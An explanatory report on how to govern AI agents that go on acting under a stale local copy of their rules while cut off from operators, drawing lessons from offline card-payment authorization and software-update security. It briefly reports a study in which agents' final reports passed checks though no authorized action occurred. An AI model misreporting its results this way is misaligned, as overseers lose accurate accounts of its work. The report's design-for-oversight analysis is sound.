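# Governing AI agents that act on stale policy during lost connectivity

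## What it means for an agent to act while cut off

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out, often with no human approving each step. Many agents work far from the people responsible for them, in a warehouse, a vehicle or a field, and carry a local copy of the rules they must follow. If an agent loses its connection to those people and keeps working, it relies on that copy, even though they may have since changed the rules or withdrawn their permission. Governing such an agent means deciding beforehand what it may do while disconnected, including whether it should stop or continue. Banks and shops have faced a similar problem for decades, because a card terminal that cannot reach the cardholder's bank must still approve or decline the payment.

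### Agents and the edge

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry how to secure AI agents. For that purpose, it defined an agent system as having at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. NIST limited its questions to agents that affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent itself. This limit is useful because it identifies the cases where a lost connection does lasting damage. An order sent to a supplier or a valve opened during an outage remains in effect when the connection returns, whereas a bad paragraph drafted by a chatbot leaves little to undo.

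*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), distinguishes agents, which act on decisions their models make while running, from ordinary software, which follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance. Both definitions are meant for language models and similar systems. But a drone that steers by image recognition can also lose its connection, as can a planetary rover working through a stored plan, so the word "agent" has to be defined broadly enough to include them.

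The agents concerned are robots, vehicles, drones, industrial controllers and purchasing software. South's examples include a fleet of delivery drones and an agent that runs a city's water network under rules such as "never exceed pressure Z". Purchasing software is already in use. When NIST launched a standards initiative for agents in February 2026, it listed shopping for goods among the things agents now do, and noted that they can work alone for hours. South also describes a Google protocol in which a user signs a "mandate" setting out what the agent may buy. For tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can then approve a purchase itself if it meets the mandate's conditions exactly.

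Engineers use "the edge" for hardware located away from the data centre. *Information technology — Cloud computing — Edge computing landscape*, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the edge as the boundary between digital and physical things, marked by networked sensors and actuators (devices, such as motors, that change something physical). Edge computing is processing and storage at or near that boundary. How near depends on what the system requires, so a computer in a lorry and a server in the back room of a depot can both qualify. ISO/IEC's reasons for putting computers there are faster responses and less data to send over networks with limited capacity.

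None of those reasons concerns permission. In *Agentic Edge AI*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Huq and Reyes describe devices that sense, reason and act using their own processors, with the cloud as an optional extra for heavy analysis or training models. They argue that a well-designed device never relies on the cloud for an immediate safety decision, because a self-driving car has to brake whether or not it has a signal. This is hard to dispute as engineering, but it settles only whether the machine is able to act alone, not whether it still has permission to. Good engineering makes the question of permission more pressing, because a machine that needs no network will not stop by itself when it loses its connection.

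An agent inside a data centre can also lose contact. South recommends that services leave permission decisions to a dedicated authorization server, which sensibly keeps control central. If that server becomes unreachable while the rest of the data centre keeps running, purchasing software there is in much the same position as a field robot that has lost its connection.

### Who decides, who enforces, and what runs between them

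A policy, as security engineers use the word, is a set of rules about what something may do. NIST's *Glossary* for its guidance on network security speaks of rules that specify "the correct or expected behavior of an entity". (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for the strategy a system learns by trial and error, which is a different thing. The policy that matters to an agent cut off from its operators is the one that people or systems with authority over it have laid down.)

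The glossary distinguishes two functions that everyday speech treats as one. A policy decision point evaluates the applicable policies to decide whether to allow a request. A policy enforcement point carries out that decision by letting the request through or blocking it. The two can run on the same machine or a continent apart, and when they are apart, carrying out decisions depends on the connection between them.

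Durham, Boyle and colleagues (2000), in *The COPS (Common Open Policy Service) Protocol*, wrote an internet standard for exactly that arrangement. In their typical case a router asks a distant policy server whether to admit a request for reserved network capacity, and then enforces the server's answer. The server can also send a decision that the router never asked for, to change something it approved earlier. Both ends exchange "keep-alive" messages, so that each notices when the other falls silent. On a failure, the steps run as follows:

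1. The router tries to reconnect, or to reach a backup server.
2. In the meantime it makes its own decisions, for which it may have a local decision point on board. To limit disruption, it can store the server's earlier decisions and go on using them for "some limited amount of time".
3. Once the connection returns, the router tells the server what it admitted in the interval, and the server may require it to submit all of its standing requests again.

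The remote server remains the authority throughout. Whenever the router can reach the server, it must send its local decision there and follow the server's response.

A document from January 2000 contains nearly all the vocabulary needed for AI agents. An agent's *local copy* is the rules or decisions it has stored. The *oversight link* is the connection through which the agent receives rules and withdrawals of permission and reports what it has done. The *disconnection window* is the time between the loss of that link and its return.

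The oversight link can fail while the agent's other connections still work. An agent may lose contact with its head office but still reach its suppliers, so it can keep acting without being able to check whether it should. When the link is silent, the agent cannot tell whether the rules are unchanged or somebody has withdrawn its permission.

### Machines that already run without a link

NASA's Curiosity rover went through a communications blackout in the winter of 2025–26. Every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and mission staff avoid sending commands past it in case they arrive scrambled. According to Thompson (2025), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*, this blackout was to last about 24 days, from 27 December to 20 January. The team had sent the rover its plan for the period a couple of weeks before Thompson wrote on 22 December. They parked the rover in a safe spot, stopped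 using the instruments on its arm several days before the blackout, and left a few background measurements running. By 30 January, the team had reconnected and was preparing to drill (Innanen, 2026, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4788-4797*).

This was an easy case. The team knew when the gap would begin and end, and reduced the rover's activities accordingly. Neither Thompson nor Innanen mentions any change of mind on Earth during the gap, so nothing suggests that the stored plan ever differed from what the team wanted. Curiosity also had little to decide. Other spacecraft are gaining more latitude. In a 2025 test, NASA had an Earth-observing satellite look ahead along its orbit, analyse the images with onboard AI and choose where to point an instrument, in under 90 seconds and without human involvement.

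The war in Ukraine is a much harsher case, because an enemy cuts the connection without warning. Jamming systems there break the radio link between pilots and their aircraft, and have brought down thousands of drones. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes newer drones that can lock onto a target by sight and hold their course after losing the signal. A pilot credited the targeting system with a hit on an apparent tank some 20 kilometres away. A defence source told the military publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of one model, the Hornet, at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. It is unknown how many of the Hornets flew out of contact.

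Civilian robots are moving in the same direction. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a Google DeepMind model built to run entirely on the robot, saying that many uses of robots have to work without an internet connection. In July 2026 the model was available only to early-access partners, so the announcement is better evidence of where manufacturers expect demand than of how such robots behave when a link fails.

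### How a card payment gets its approval

The standard account of card payments has four parties, which Payment Expert's *The four-party card model* (2026) lists as the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer and the acquirer. The issuer is the bank that gave out the card, and the acquirer is the merchant's bank. Visa and Mastercard are the networks that connect these two banks. The account also has to include the terminal, the device at the till that reads the card. Congressional Research Service's *Merchant Discount, Interchange, and Other Transaction Fees* assigns the terminal to another firm, the payment processor.

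The UK's Payment Systems Regulator sets out the stages of an ordinary card approval, which is a round trip between the shop and the card's issuer. The customer presents a card, and the terminal reads it. The shop sends an authorization request to its acquirer, which passes it through the card network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer travels back to the acquirer. The acquirer tells the shop, which completes or refuses the sale.

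In the network engineering terms used earlier, the card issuer is the decision point, the payment terminal is the enforcement point, and the acquirer and card network connect them and serve as an oversight link. When that link breaks, the terminal and the card may still be able to approve a payment by themselves, within limits set beforehand. The payments industry calls this offline authorization.

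NIST's notice of January 2026 asked whether fields outside AI and cybersecurity had practices or findings that could help with agents. Card payments are a strong candidate. For decades the industry has made decisions without the authority that would normally make them, under written rules that it has tested on a very large scale and revised. Its mistakes cost money, so somebody counts the losses and somebody has to bear them. The industry has also always had to deal with people who want the check to fail, such as the holder of a stolen card, who benefits when the terminal cannot contact the bank. This makes payments a tougher test than most systems that only have to survive accidental outages.

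The first obvious difference between a payment card and an agent is that the agent plans its own actions. A card carries a few limits and takes part in a yes-or-no decision about one payment at a time. A person proposes each payment and can only be at one till at once. An agent holds the permission and also generates the next request. South gives the example of an advertising agent told to shift a budget towards whatever gets the most clicks, where one sentence from an analyst can turn into hundreds of separate actions within seconds. A limit that works on cards because shoppers are slow may therefore not work on software, so any lesson from payments needs checking against this difference before anyone relies on it.

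### An invented example: the depot

The following case is invented, and its numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

At a haulage company's repair depot, an AI agent monitors the stock of spare parts and buys replacements. Head office has given it permission to place any order of up to 200 euros, with no daily limit and no end date. Software at the depot checks each order against a copy of that permission stored on a computer there. The agent places 12 orders an hour, evenly spaced. Its orders reach suppliers over a separate connection, which works all day.

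At 09:00 the link between the depot and head office fails. At 09:10 head office withdraws the agent's permission to make purchases, but the message cannot get through. At 15:00 the link returns, the withdrawal arrives, and head office sees for the first time what the agent has bought.

| Time | Event | Orders since 09:00 | Most they can have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The link fails | 0 | 0 euros |
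| 09:10 | Head office withdraws permission | 2 | 400 euros |
| 15:00 | The link returns | 72 | 14,400 euros |

The agent is disconnected for six hours and places 72 orders, all of which pass the check at the depot. For the first ten minutes its copy of the rules is still correct, and head office would have allowed the two orders it places. In the remaining five hours and 50 minutes it places 70 orders, worth up to 14,000 euros, without permission.

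## Stale policy and how it differs from old or bad policy

A policy is stale when the local copy no longer matches the rules in force, so a copy can become stale without changing. The depot's copy of the buying permission is correct at 09:05. By 09:15 the same file is stale, because somebody at head office has changed the permission.

A copy's age is different from its staleness. Its age is *t* − *c*, where *t* is the present and *c* is the time when the depot last confirmed the copy with head office. The copy is stale only if head office changed the rules at a time *w* between *c* and *t* and has not since reversed the change. In the example, *c* is 09:00 and *w* is 09:10, so by 15:00 the copy is six hours old and has been stale for five hours and 50 minutes.

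The depot's software can work out the copy's age from its own clock, but not whether the copy is stale, because only head office knows *w*. Any safeguard that runs only on the depot's computer therefore has to rely on age, which is a poor guide to staleness. A rule that nobody has changed in three years is old but still in force, while a copy goes stale almost immediately if head office changes the rule a minute after the last confirmation.

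### Bad rules and disobedient agents

A policy can be up to date and still be badly written. With no daily limit, the depot's agent can spend 2,400 euros an hour even when the link is working. Mindburn, a small lab that has published an undated research note on stale policy, acknowledges that "a fresh but permissive policy can still allow bad actions." Faster updates don't fix a rule like this one, because somebody has to rewrite it.

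Stale policy also differs from an agent breaking its rules. If the depot's agent got around the check and placed an order for 350 euros, it would be breaking rules that its copy stated correctly. The 70 orders after 09:10 all complied with the copy, but the copy was out of date, so a more obedient model would have placed them too.

After an incident, an investigator can tell these cases apart by comparing each action with the agent's local copy of the rules and with the rules in force at the time. An action that violates the local copy points to an agent that ignored its rules or a broken check. One that follows the local copy but violates the rules in force points to stale policy. If an action follows both and still does harm, the rules are bad. This comparison works only if the system recorded which rules it applied. Mindburn recommends storing a fingerprint of the policy with every decision,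 along with the policy's issue and expiry times and the result of any freshness check.

### Six kinds of staleness

Mindburn divides stale policy into six kinds. The examples below are invented and use the same depot.

| Kind | What has gone wrong | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The copy is older than the operator accepts | The operator accepts copies up to four hours old, and it is now 13:30 |
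| Revocation | Somebody has withdrawn a permission, approval or key since the copy was issued | Head office withdraws the buying permission at 09:10 |
| Schema | A tool has changed, so the rules no longer describe what it does | A supplier's order form switches from total prices to prices per item, and the 200-euro check reads the wrong figure |
| Threat data | The detection rules are older than the risk calls for | The list of fraudulent suppliers is last month's |
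| Distribution | The latest signed release has not arrived | Head office lowers the limit to 100 euros, and the depot still has the old release |
| Replay | Nobody can retrieve the old rules needed to check a past decision | An auditor asks in December about an order from March, and nobody kept March's rules |

This is a broader use of the word than the definition above. Revocation and distribution staleness fit that definition directly. Age is only a warning sign, because the copy at 13:30 may still be correct. With schema staleness, the copy may match head office's rules word for word and still be wrong because the order form has changed. Replay staleness hampers the investigation afterwards but does not affect the decision itself.

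The kinds also overlap. By 13:30 the depot has age, revocation and distribution staleness at once. Mindburn separates them because operators have to respond differently to each, and it calls for the system to log a distinct reason code. That is sensible for a connected system, but much harder during an outage. The depot's software can use the clock to work out the age of its rules and threat data. If it can still reach the supplier, it can compare the current order form with a fingerprint stored alongside the policy. It cannot detect a withdrawal or a release that never arrived, and those kinds caused the damage in the example.

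### Old data with a valid signature

Mindburn's note is an analysis without experiments, but its advice on distributing rules draws on a much better established source, The Update Framework, which is a specification for protecting software updates. Work on the framework began in late 2009 and built on research that had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. A computer checking a server for newer software is in much the same position as the depot checking for newer rules.

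The Update Framework's *Security* page describes attackers who exploit that position. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the client (the computer asking for updates) has already received. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering files the client already has, so it never detects newer ones. A mix-and-match attack combines files that never existed together on the server. The files can all be genuine and correctly signed, because a signature proves who issued a file but not that nothing newer exists.

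The defence relies on a small "timestamp" file, which an automated process at the publisher signs afresh at regular intervals. It carries a version number, an expiry date and a fingerprint of the current list of files. After updating its set of trusted keys, the client proceeds as follows:

1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
2. It compares the version number with the last one it accepted. A lower number means a possible rollback, so the client rejects the file.
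3. It compares the expiry date with the time at which the update began. If the file has expired, the client aborts and reports a possible freeze.
4. It follows the fingerprints and version numbers to the remaining files, confirming that they belong together.

A client can compare versions using only what it has stored, so even a disconnected machine can refuse a copy older than the one it has. Only the publisher can confirm whether a newer version exists, so the client relies on an expiry date instead. An attacker can keep the client on old data until that date, after which the client can detect that something is wrong but not what changed. The Update Framework treats blocked updates as unavoidable when an attacker controls the connection, and it leaves the response to whoever builds the update system.

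During a freeze, unlike an ordinary outage, the link appears to work, so software that only checks for lost contact would not detect the freeze.

### Copies that permit too much or too little

Most discussion of stale policy concerns copies that permit too much, like the depot's after 09:10, but a stale copy can also permit too little. If head office had instead raised the limit to 500 euros during the outage so that the depot could buy a gearbox, the agent would have refused a purchase it had permission to make, and a lorry would have stayed off the road. A single change can cause both errors. If head office replaces permission to buy tyres with permission to buy brake parts, the old copy still allows tyre purchases and blocks purchases of brake parts.

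Expiry dates limit how long an agent can use a withdrawn permission, but they do not help it learn of a new one. They also block permissions that nobody has withdrawn. If the only measure is the number of forbidden actions, a system that never acts gets a perfect score.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, designed a score to expose that kind of system. *D* is 1 if a prohibited action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. *A* is 1 if the authorized action that the task requires is completed, and 0 otherwise. The score is

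*C* = (1 − *D*) × *A*

so a system that refuses everything has *D* = 0 and *A* = 0, and scores zero.

Their October 2026 paper includes tests of what happens when policy changes. Teams of two, four or eight language-model agents passed information along and proposed an action. Between versions, the policy switched from allowing the action to forbidding it, or the reverse. They evaluated each way of handling the change 240 times, and the current policy authorized the action in 120 of those evaluations.

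| How the agents handled the change | Forbidden actions carried out | Authorized actions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the cached policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it, then passed a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Agents on the cached policy carried out a forbidden action in 120 evaluations, half of the total. The current policy did not authorize the action in exactly 120 cases, so the rate reflects the make-up of the test. It is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, where few rules change between one action and the next. The result shows that obeying the cached policy did not prevent forbidden actions, since every proposal was valid under the version the agents had seen.

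Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the forbidden actions. Adding the version check prevented the last one but also held back 37 authorized actions. The check required each proposal to be correctly tied to its history and to the exact action it named, and only 170 of 240 proposals passed. Whether the check is worth adding depends on how the harm from a forbidden action compares with the harm from holding back authorized ones. It may well be worth adding for a large bank transfer, but it probably isn't for spare parts.

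In a separate set of cases, agents had already prepared their proposals under the old policy. The version check blocked all the wrong actions, but the agents supplied none of the 120 authorized actions. Zhang and colleagues then had the system explain the mismatch and give the agents one chance to try again. All 240 cases went to a second attempt, and none produced an acceptable proposal. Agents that wrote their proposals from the updated policy supplied all 120 authorized actions.

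Blocking a stale action is easier than supplying the right one, because a gate only has to detect an outdated version number. To supply the right action, an agent has to know what the new rules allow and write a new proposal that follows them. Its failure to do so can also be hard to see from outside. When the gate blocked the stale proposals, the agents' final reports still passed the test's check every time, although no authorized action had gone through. Newer models might recover better, since the study's models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, were well behind the best available by October 2026.

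The results are less encouraging than they look for a disconnected agent, because the only method that supplied every authorized action was rereading the current policy, which such an agent cannot do.

### Authority epochs

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a counter called an authority epoch, which serves as the version number in a version check. It goes up by one whenever the set of actions an agent may take grows or shrinks, and otherwise stays the same. Each approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved. Just before the action takes effect, a gateway compares that epoch with the current one and refuses the action if they differ. The agent can then request approval again under the current epoch.

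In Shajari's example, a trading order is approved under epoch 41 and then waits in a queue. Before it reaches the market, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, and the epoch moves to 42. A gateway that checks epochs refuses the order, but a program that treats everything in the queue as approved would send it.

In that example, the limit fell even though nobody edited the policy. The policy ties the limit to whatever evidence applies at the time, and the applicable evidence had changed. An agent could therefore hold a perfect copy of the written policy and still act on an outdated permission, if the facts that determine the permission have changed.

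Shajari tested a prototype on an open-source trading system with a simulated broker:

- When the market left the conditions under which the agent had been evaluated, its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, it lost permission to trade live, and the epoch moved from 1 to 2. When normal conditions returned, the permissions came back under epoch 3. Under the matching rule, an approval left over from epoch 1 would still fail.
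- A change to the colour theme of a dashboard left the epoch alone, and an earlier approval remained good.
- When the agent presented an approval from epoch 1 after the move to epoch 2, the gateway refused it, and the broker received no calls.

The tests did not cover the harder parts of the problem. The stale approval went straight to the gateway, so the queue in the example was not tested. No outside broker compared epochs, and no test covered a change that arrives after the gateway's check but before the broker accepts the order. The gateway also had the current epoch, which it could not receive during an outage. If the depot used epochs, head office's withdrawal at 09:10 might move the counter from 7 to 8, but the depot's gateway would still hold 7. All 70 orders would carry 7 and pass.

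Shajari's design addresses this but is untested. A remote gateway may rely on a stored epoch for a limited time, after which it must refuse the action or seek full approval online. Shajari acknowledges that storing the epoch cannot guarantee it is current, so the design still relies on the stored epoch's age.

### What deployed systems do by default

Open Policy Agent is a widely used program that answers permission requests for other software. It downloads its rules in "bundles" from a server, and a sample configuration has it check for new bundles every 10 to 20 seconds. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* documentation, if a new bundle fails its signature check, the program keeps using the one it has and reports the failure. An optional setting saves bundles to disk so that the program can restart with the last active bundle and keep answering requests when it cannot reach the server.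 The setting is off by default, so if the program restarts during an outage, it has no saved bundle to load.

The documentation gives no time limit for using a saved bundle. The file that describes a bundle has a field for its revision but none for an expiry date. A signature can include the time of signing, but the program ignores it during verification, so the check establishes who wrote the rules but not how old they are. By contrast, a client library for The Update Framework, which is used for software updates, loads expired files only if a developer selects a setting named "Unsafe", according to its documentation on Docs.rs.

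Azure IoT Edge, Microsoft's software for running cloud programs on local devices, goes further in letting devices keep working offline. According to Microsoft's *Extended offline operation with Azure IoT Edge*, a device can work offline indefinitely after one synchronization with the cloud. Microsoft's training material explains that during this time the local hub authenticates other devices and software modules in place of the cloud. In practice, offline operation may last only until the device's certificates expire, according to a forum user in *IoT Edge offline capabilities (not extended)*, but that answer concerns an early release.

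Microsoft does set a default time limit on messages waiting to go to the cloud. They last 7,200 seconds, or two hours, according to Microsoft's *Configure an IoT Edge device time-to-live and message storage*, which shows users how to extend this to two weeks. With the default setting, a device can therefore keep running after the records of its earlier actions have expired. If the depot's agent reported its orders only through such a queue, at 15:00 head office would receive messages about roughly 24 of the 72 orders.

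Head office might not know the depot was offline. Microsoft notes that a disconnected device cannot update its status, so the online portal can keep showing "200 OK".

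## Offline authorization: how a card terminal approves a payment alone

The chip on a payment card stores a copy of the issuing bank's rules. These include limits on how much the cardholder may spend, and how many payments they may make, before a terminal has to contact the bank again.

Cards and terminals from different companies can apply these limits together during an outage because they follow a shared standard, EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. EMVCo's *EMV Integrated Circuit Card Specifications for Payment Systems, Book 3* (2022) sets out the order of the steps.

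### What the terminal checks

1. The terminal checks that the card is genuine. It verifies the digital signatures on the card's data, using keys that it already holds. Many chips also sign a fresh number from the terminal, which somebody with only a copy of the data could not do.
2. It checks the restrictions on the card, such as the start and expiry dates and the kinds of transaction the issuer allows (goods or cash, for instance, at home or abroad).
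3. It checks the cardholder, often by PIN. The chip can compare the PIN with its own record, so this step needs no network.
4. It assesses the risk of the payment from the amount, a random draw and a count of recent offline payments.
5. It compares its findings with its own rules and the issuer's, and proposes an outcome to the chip.

A card could pass all of these checks an hour after its owner closed the account. The signatures prove which bank issued the card, but, as with signed software updates, they cannot show whether the issuer has since revoked it.

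The risk checks limit the damage from such cases. The simplest is the floor limit, the amount at or above which the terminal must ask the issuer. On its own it would be easy to exploit, because anyone who knew the limit could stay below it. Terminals that can approve payments offline therefore also send a random share of the smaller payments to the issuer, with a higher chance for larger amounts. For an amount *a* between a threshold *T* and the floor limit *F*, the chance is

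*p* = *p*₁ + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × (*a* − *T*) / (*F* − *T*)

where *p*₁ is the chance for payments below the threshold and *p*₂ is the maximum. Suppose the floor limit is 100 euros, the threshold is 40 euros, and the two chances are 10% and 50%. A 20-euro payment then has a 10% chance of going to the issuer, and a 70-euro payment has a 30% chance.

The count of offline payments matters more in an outage, when payments picked at random for online approval can't reach the issuer. A card's chip has no battery to run a clock, so it can't measure the age of its rules in hours and counts payments instead. Its transaction counter goes up by one with each payment, and the chip stores the counter's value at the last online approval. The difference is the number of payments since that approval. The issuer can set two limits on this number. Above the lower limit, the terminal should go online if it can.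 Above the upper limit, it should refuse the payment if it can't go online.

To propose an outcome, the terminal records its findings as yes-or-no flags and compares them with three pairs of codes, as Visa (2017) explains in its guidance for US terminals. In each pair, one code is stored in the terminal and the other comes from the issuer through the card. If the flags match either "denial" code, the terminal requests a refusal. If they match either "online" code, it contacts the issuer. It uses the "default" codes only if it cannot reach the issuer, and a match with either of them also means refusal.

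Visa publishes the minimum codes that a terminal must carry. With a floor limit above zero, those codes would work as follows:

| What the terminal has found | If the link works | If the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| The card does not allow this kind of transaction | Refuse | Refuse |
| The card has expired | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
| The amount is at or above the floor limit | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
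| Offline payments exceed the upper limit | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
| Offline payments exceed the lower limit only | Ask the issuer | No objection |
| The random draw picked this payment | Ask the issuer | No objection |

The issuer's codes on the card can add reasons to refuse. The distinction between the last two rows and those above them is useful because it separates findings that make a check desirable from findings that rule out payment without one. Whoever writes the codes has to sort the findings into these groups before any outage begins. The depot's permission to buy parts makes no such distinction, so its software treats the 72nd unconfirmed order like the first.

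### What the chip sends back

The terminal only proposes an outcome. The card's chip then applies the issuer's limits and returns one of three kinds of cryptogram. A cryptogram is a short code that the chip calculates from the payment details, using a secret key it shares with the issuer.

| Cryptogram | Meaning | What it commits the parties to |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction Certificate (TC) | The chip approves the payment | The shop can submit the payment for settlement, with the TC as evidence that the issuer's card approved it |
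| Authorization Request Cryptogram (ARQC) | The issuer must decide | Nothing yet. The issuer can use the code to confirm that the request came from a genuine card |
| Application Authentication Cryptogram (AAC) | The chip declines the payment | No sale has been authorized, and the shop should not submit the AAC for settlement as an approval |

The chip can be stricter than the terminal but never more lenient. If the terminal proposes approving the payment, the chip may approve, go online or decline. If the terminal proposes going online, the chip may agree or decline. If the terminal proposes declining, the chip must decline. So if a mistake makes either the chip or the terminal too permissive, the other may still stop the payment.

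In markets where terminals prefer to go online, the chip usually has to respond twice before it can approve a payment offline. *Merchant Processing During Communications Disruptions* (2016) describes the sequence. It was published by the EMV Migration Forum, an industry body that helped the United States adopt chip cards. The chip first produces an ARQC (a request for online authorization), and the terminal tries to send it to the issuer. If no response arrives, the terminal asks the chip for a final decision, which can only be a TC (approval) or an AAC (decline). The chip may approve if the amount is below both the terminal's floor limit and the limits the issuer set on the card.

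A TC is strong evidence about who approved the payment, but it does not always guarantee that the shop will be paid, because that also depends on the network's rules. The forum warns that if a network's floor limit is zero, or the shop approves a payment above the limit, the payment may settle without protecting the shop if the customer has insufficient funds.

### How an issuer changes the rules on a card

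An issuer can't update a card until the customer next makes a payment that the terminal sends to the issuer for approval. The issuer can then attach commands, known as an issuer script, to its response. The terminal passes them to the chip, which carries them out. EMVCo's specification includes commands to block a card or change its PIN, and issuers can also use scripts to change spending limits.

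Suppose a bank decides on Monday to cut a customer's offline limit from 200 euros to 50, but the customer doesn't pay online again until Thursday. Until then, the chip can still approve up to 200 euros offline, and neither the chip nor any terminal can detect that the chip's copy of the rules is stale.

The change may not arrive on Thursday either. Cryptomathic's *Mastering Offline Card Updates* says that a script can fail because of the terminal, the card's status or the connection, and that some combinations of card and terminal don't support scripts at all. Cryptomathic has a reason to emphasize the difficulty, since it sells software that saves failed scripts for a later payment, delivers the most important one first and checks the reported result. But the difficulty is real for anyone who needs to change rules on a device that is out of contact, because sending an update doesn't confirm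 that the device has applied it.

The counters on the chip limit the losses from a stale copy of the rules and bring the card back into contact with the issuer. A customer who keeps paying offline eventually reaches the limit, and from then on the card needs an online approval, which also lets the issuer send new rules. This works only if the customer still wants to use the card, since nothing makes an unused card go online.

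Cryptomathic reports that from 2027 Mastercard recommends that issuers be able to change offline limits by script. One method it describes is to issue new cards with low limits and raise them once the customer has built up a good record. An operator could similarly let an AI agent do very little offline at first and extend its permissions after it has worked well under supervision. Risk is easier for the bank to judge, though, because a customer's past payments are fairly direct evidence of the risk of the next one, whereas an agent's record on routine orders may be weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual one.

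Some shops in the United States have given up updating cards through issuer scripts in exchange for faster checkout. Visa's Quick Chip lets customers remove their card before the issuer's response arrives, so the card can't receive a script. Visa reasons that scripts aren't needed where every payment goes online. That is sound as long as the issuer makes every decision, but a card that has to make decisions offline needs a way to get new rules.

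### Handing over the goods and asking later

A shop can also keep selling during an outage without offline approval. Under deferred authorization, also called store and forward, it takes the payment details and asks the issuer for approval once the connection returns. Both methods produce a queue of payments to send, and the customer may not notice a difference. However, under deferred authorization the customer leaves before anyone entitled to approve the payment has done so, whereas in offline authorization the issuer has decided in advance what the chip may approve.

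With a chip card, the steps are as follows:

1. The chip produces an ARQC, and the terminal tries to send it to the issuer.
2. No response arrives, so the terminal and chip end the attempt with an offline decline.
3. The shop decides to let the customer take the goods anyway, and stores the ARQC with the payment details.
4. When the link returns, the shop sends the stored request, and the issuer approves or declines it.

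By the third step, the only device at the till that applies the issuer's rules has declined the payment. The shop is taking a commercial risk, because it may have to bear the loss if the issuer later declines as well. It can't keep asking until it gets an approval, because US debit networks allow only one deferred decision per payment, according to the EMV Migration Forum.

Visa considers the risk "typically small" and suggests estimating it by applying the shop's usual decline rate to the payments it expects to take during an outage. If a shop expects 400 sales averaging 30 euros, and issuers normally decline 2% of its payments by value, its expected loss is 2% of 12,000 euros, or 240 euros. This assumes that customers during an outage are much like the shop's usual customers. If people learn that the shop is accepting every card, the usual decline rate could be far too low. Visa also advises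 shops to watch for repeat purchases and limit their total value, which restores some of the control that the chip's counters would have provided.

Visa and the EMV Migration Forum disagree about how much a shop can learn from the terminal. The forum suggests that shops check the terminal's flags, if the card and terminal support them, for signs of an expired card, a failed PIN check or a counterfeit. Visa strongly recommends against using the flags to choose which payments to defer, because most of them relate to offline functions that most US cards lack. If Visa is right, the shop must judge by the amount and the contents of the basket, with hardly any evidence about the card.

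An even looser option is force posting, in which the shop sends a payment for settlement without asking the issuer. The forum says issuers should try to process such payments unless the account is delinquent or they have closed or suspended it for fraud, but the shop may bear the loss if the customer's bank disputes the payment.

Deferred payments also make the records harder to interpret. If a customer visits three shops during an outage, the card's chip might number the payments 41, 42 and 43, and the issuer could receive them in the order 43, 41, 42. Out-of-order numbers can look suspicious, but the forum reports that networks caution issuers against declining payments for that reason alone. Anyone reviewing an agent's actions after an outage should expect the same problem, because legitimate records from several disconnected sites will also arrive late and out of order.

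The term "deferred authorization" is dangerous for agents because it sounds like a form of approval. Software at the depot could place all 72 orders during the outage and send head office 72 requests for permission at 15:00. Head office could refuse them, but some of the parts might already be on a lorry. If the software held each order until head office approved it, nothing would need undoing, though the depot might run out of parts. A system that queues requests can work either way, so its designers need to specify whether it acts before approval or waits for it.

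### Online-only terminals and Mastercard's new requirement

Visa's US guidance and Mastercard's plans for Europe take opposite approaches to the same kind of outage. The US configuration sets the floor limit at zero, so the terminal flags every payment for the issuer. If the issuer is unreachable, the terminal refuses the payment under the default codes. Visa chose this because the existing US network was, in its words, "robust, real-time, and always online". Terminals that never approve payments offline are also simpler to build and test, and they don't need the keys for checking cards offline.

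According to the EMV Migration Forum, US debit cards generally work only online, but nothing technical would stop issuers from using the chip's offline features if the industry built the infrastructure.

Mastercard will require all its new cards in Europe to support offline payments from February 2027, and new or replacement terminals to do so from May 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bezahlen beim Stromausfall* (2026). On its website, Mastercard lists "enabling offline payments" among its commitments to Europe and points to the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which by its count disrupted digital payments for about 55 million people.

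| | Visa's US online-only configuration (2017) | Mastercard's European requirement (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payment a terminal can approve offline | None | Up to 200 euros with chip and PIN, or less if the issuer sets a lower limit |
| Usual result if the link fails | The chip and terminal decline | The chip and terminal can approve within the limits |
| Who can let the sale go ahead | The shop, at its own risk | The issuer, through limits set beforehand |
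| Changing the rules on the card | Quick Chip drops issuer scripts | Mastercard recommends that issuers be able to send them |

The US configuration is the more cautious of the two for the issuer, but a refusal at the till does not always stop the sale. Visa advises shops with unreliable connections to consider deferred authorization, so the decision can fall to a shop assistant or whoever sets the shop's policy, with less information than the issuer had when it set the card's limits. Similarly, if an agent stops whenever it loses contact, staff at the site may find another way to get the work done, and they may know less than head office about why the rules are there.

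Mastercard's requirement has gaps too. The terminal still needs electricity, so a shop without backup power can't use it in a blackout. Mastercard expects the changeover to take three to five years, because existing cards and terminals will not convert automatically. Until then, a payment can't be approved offline if either the card or the terminal is an old one.

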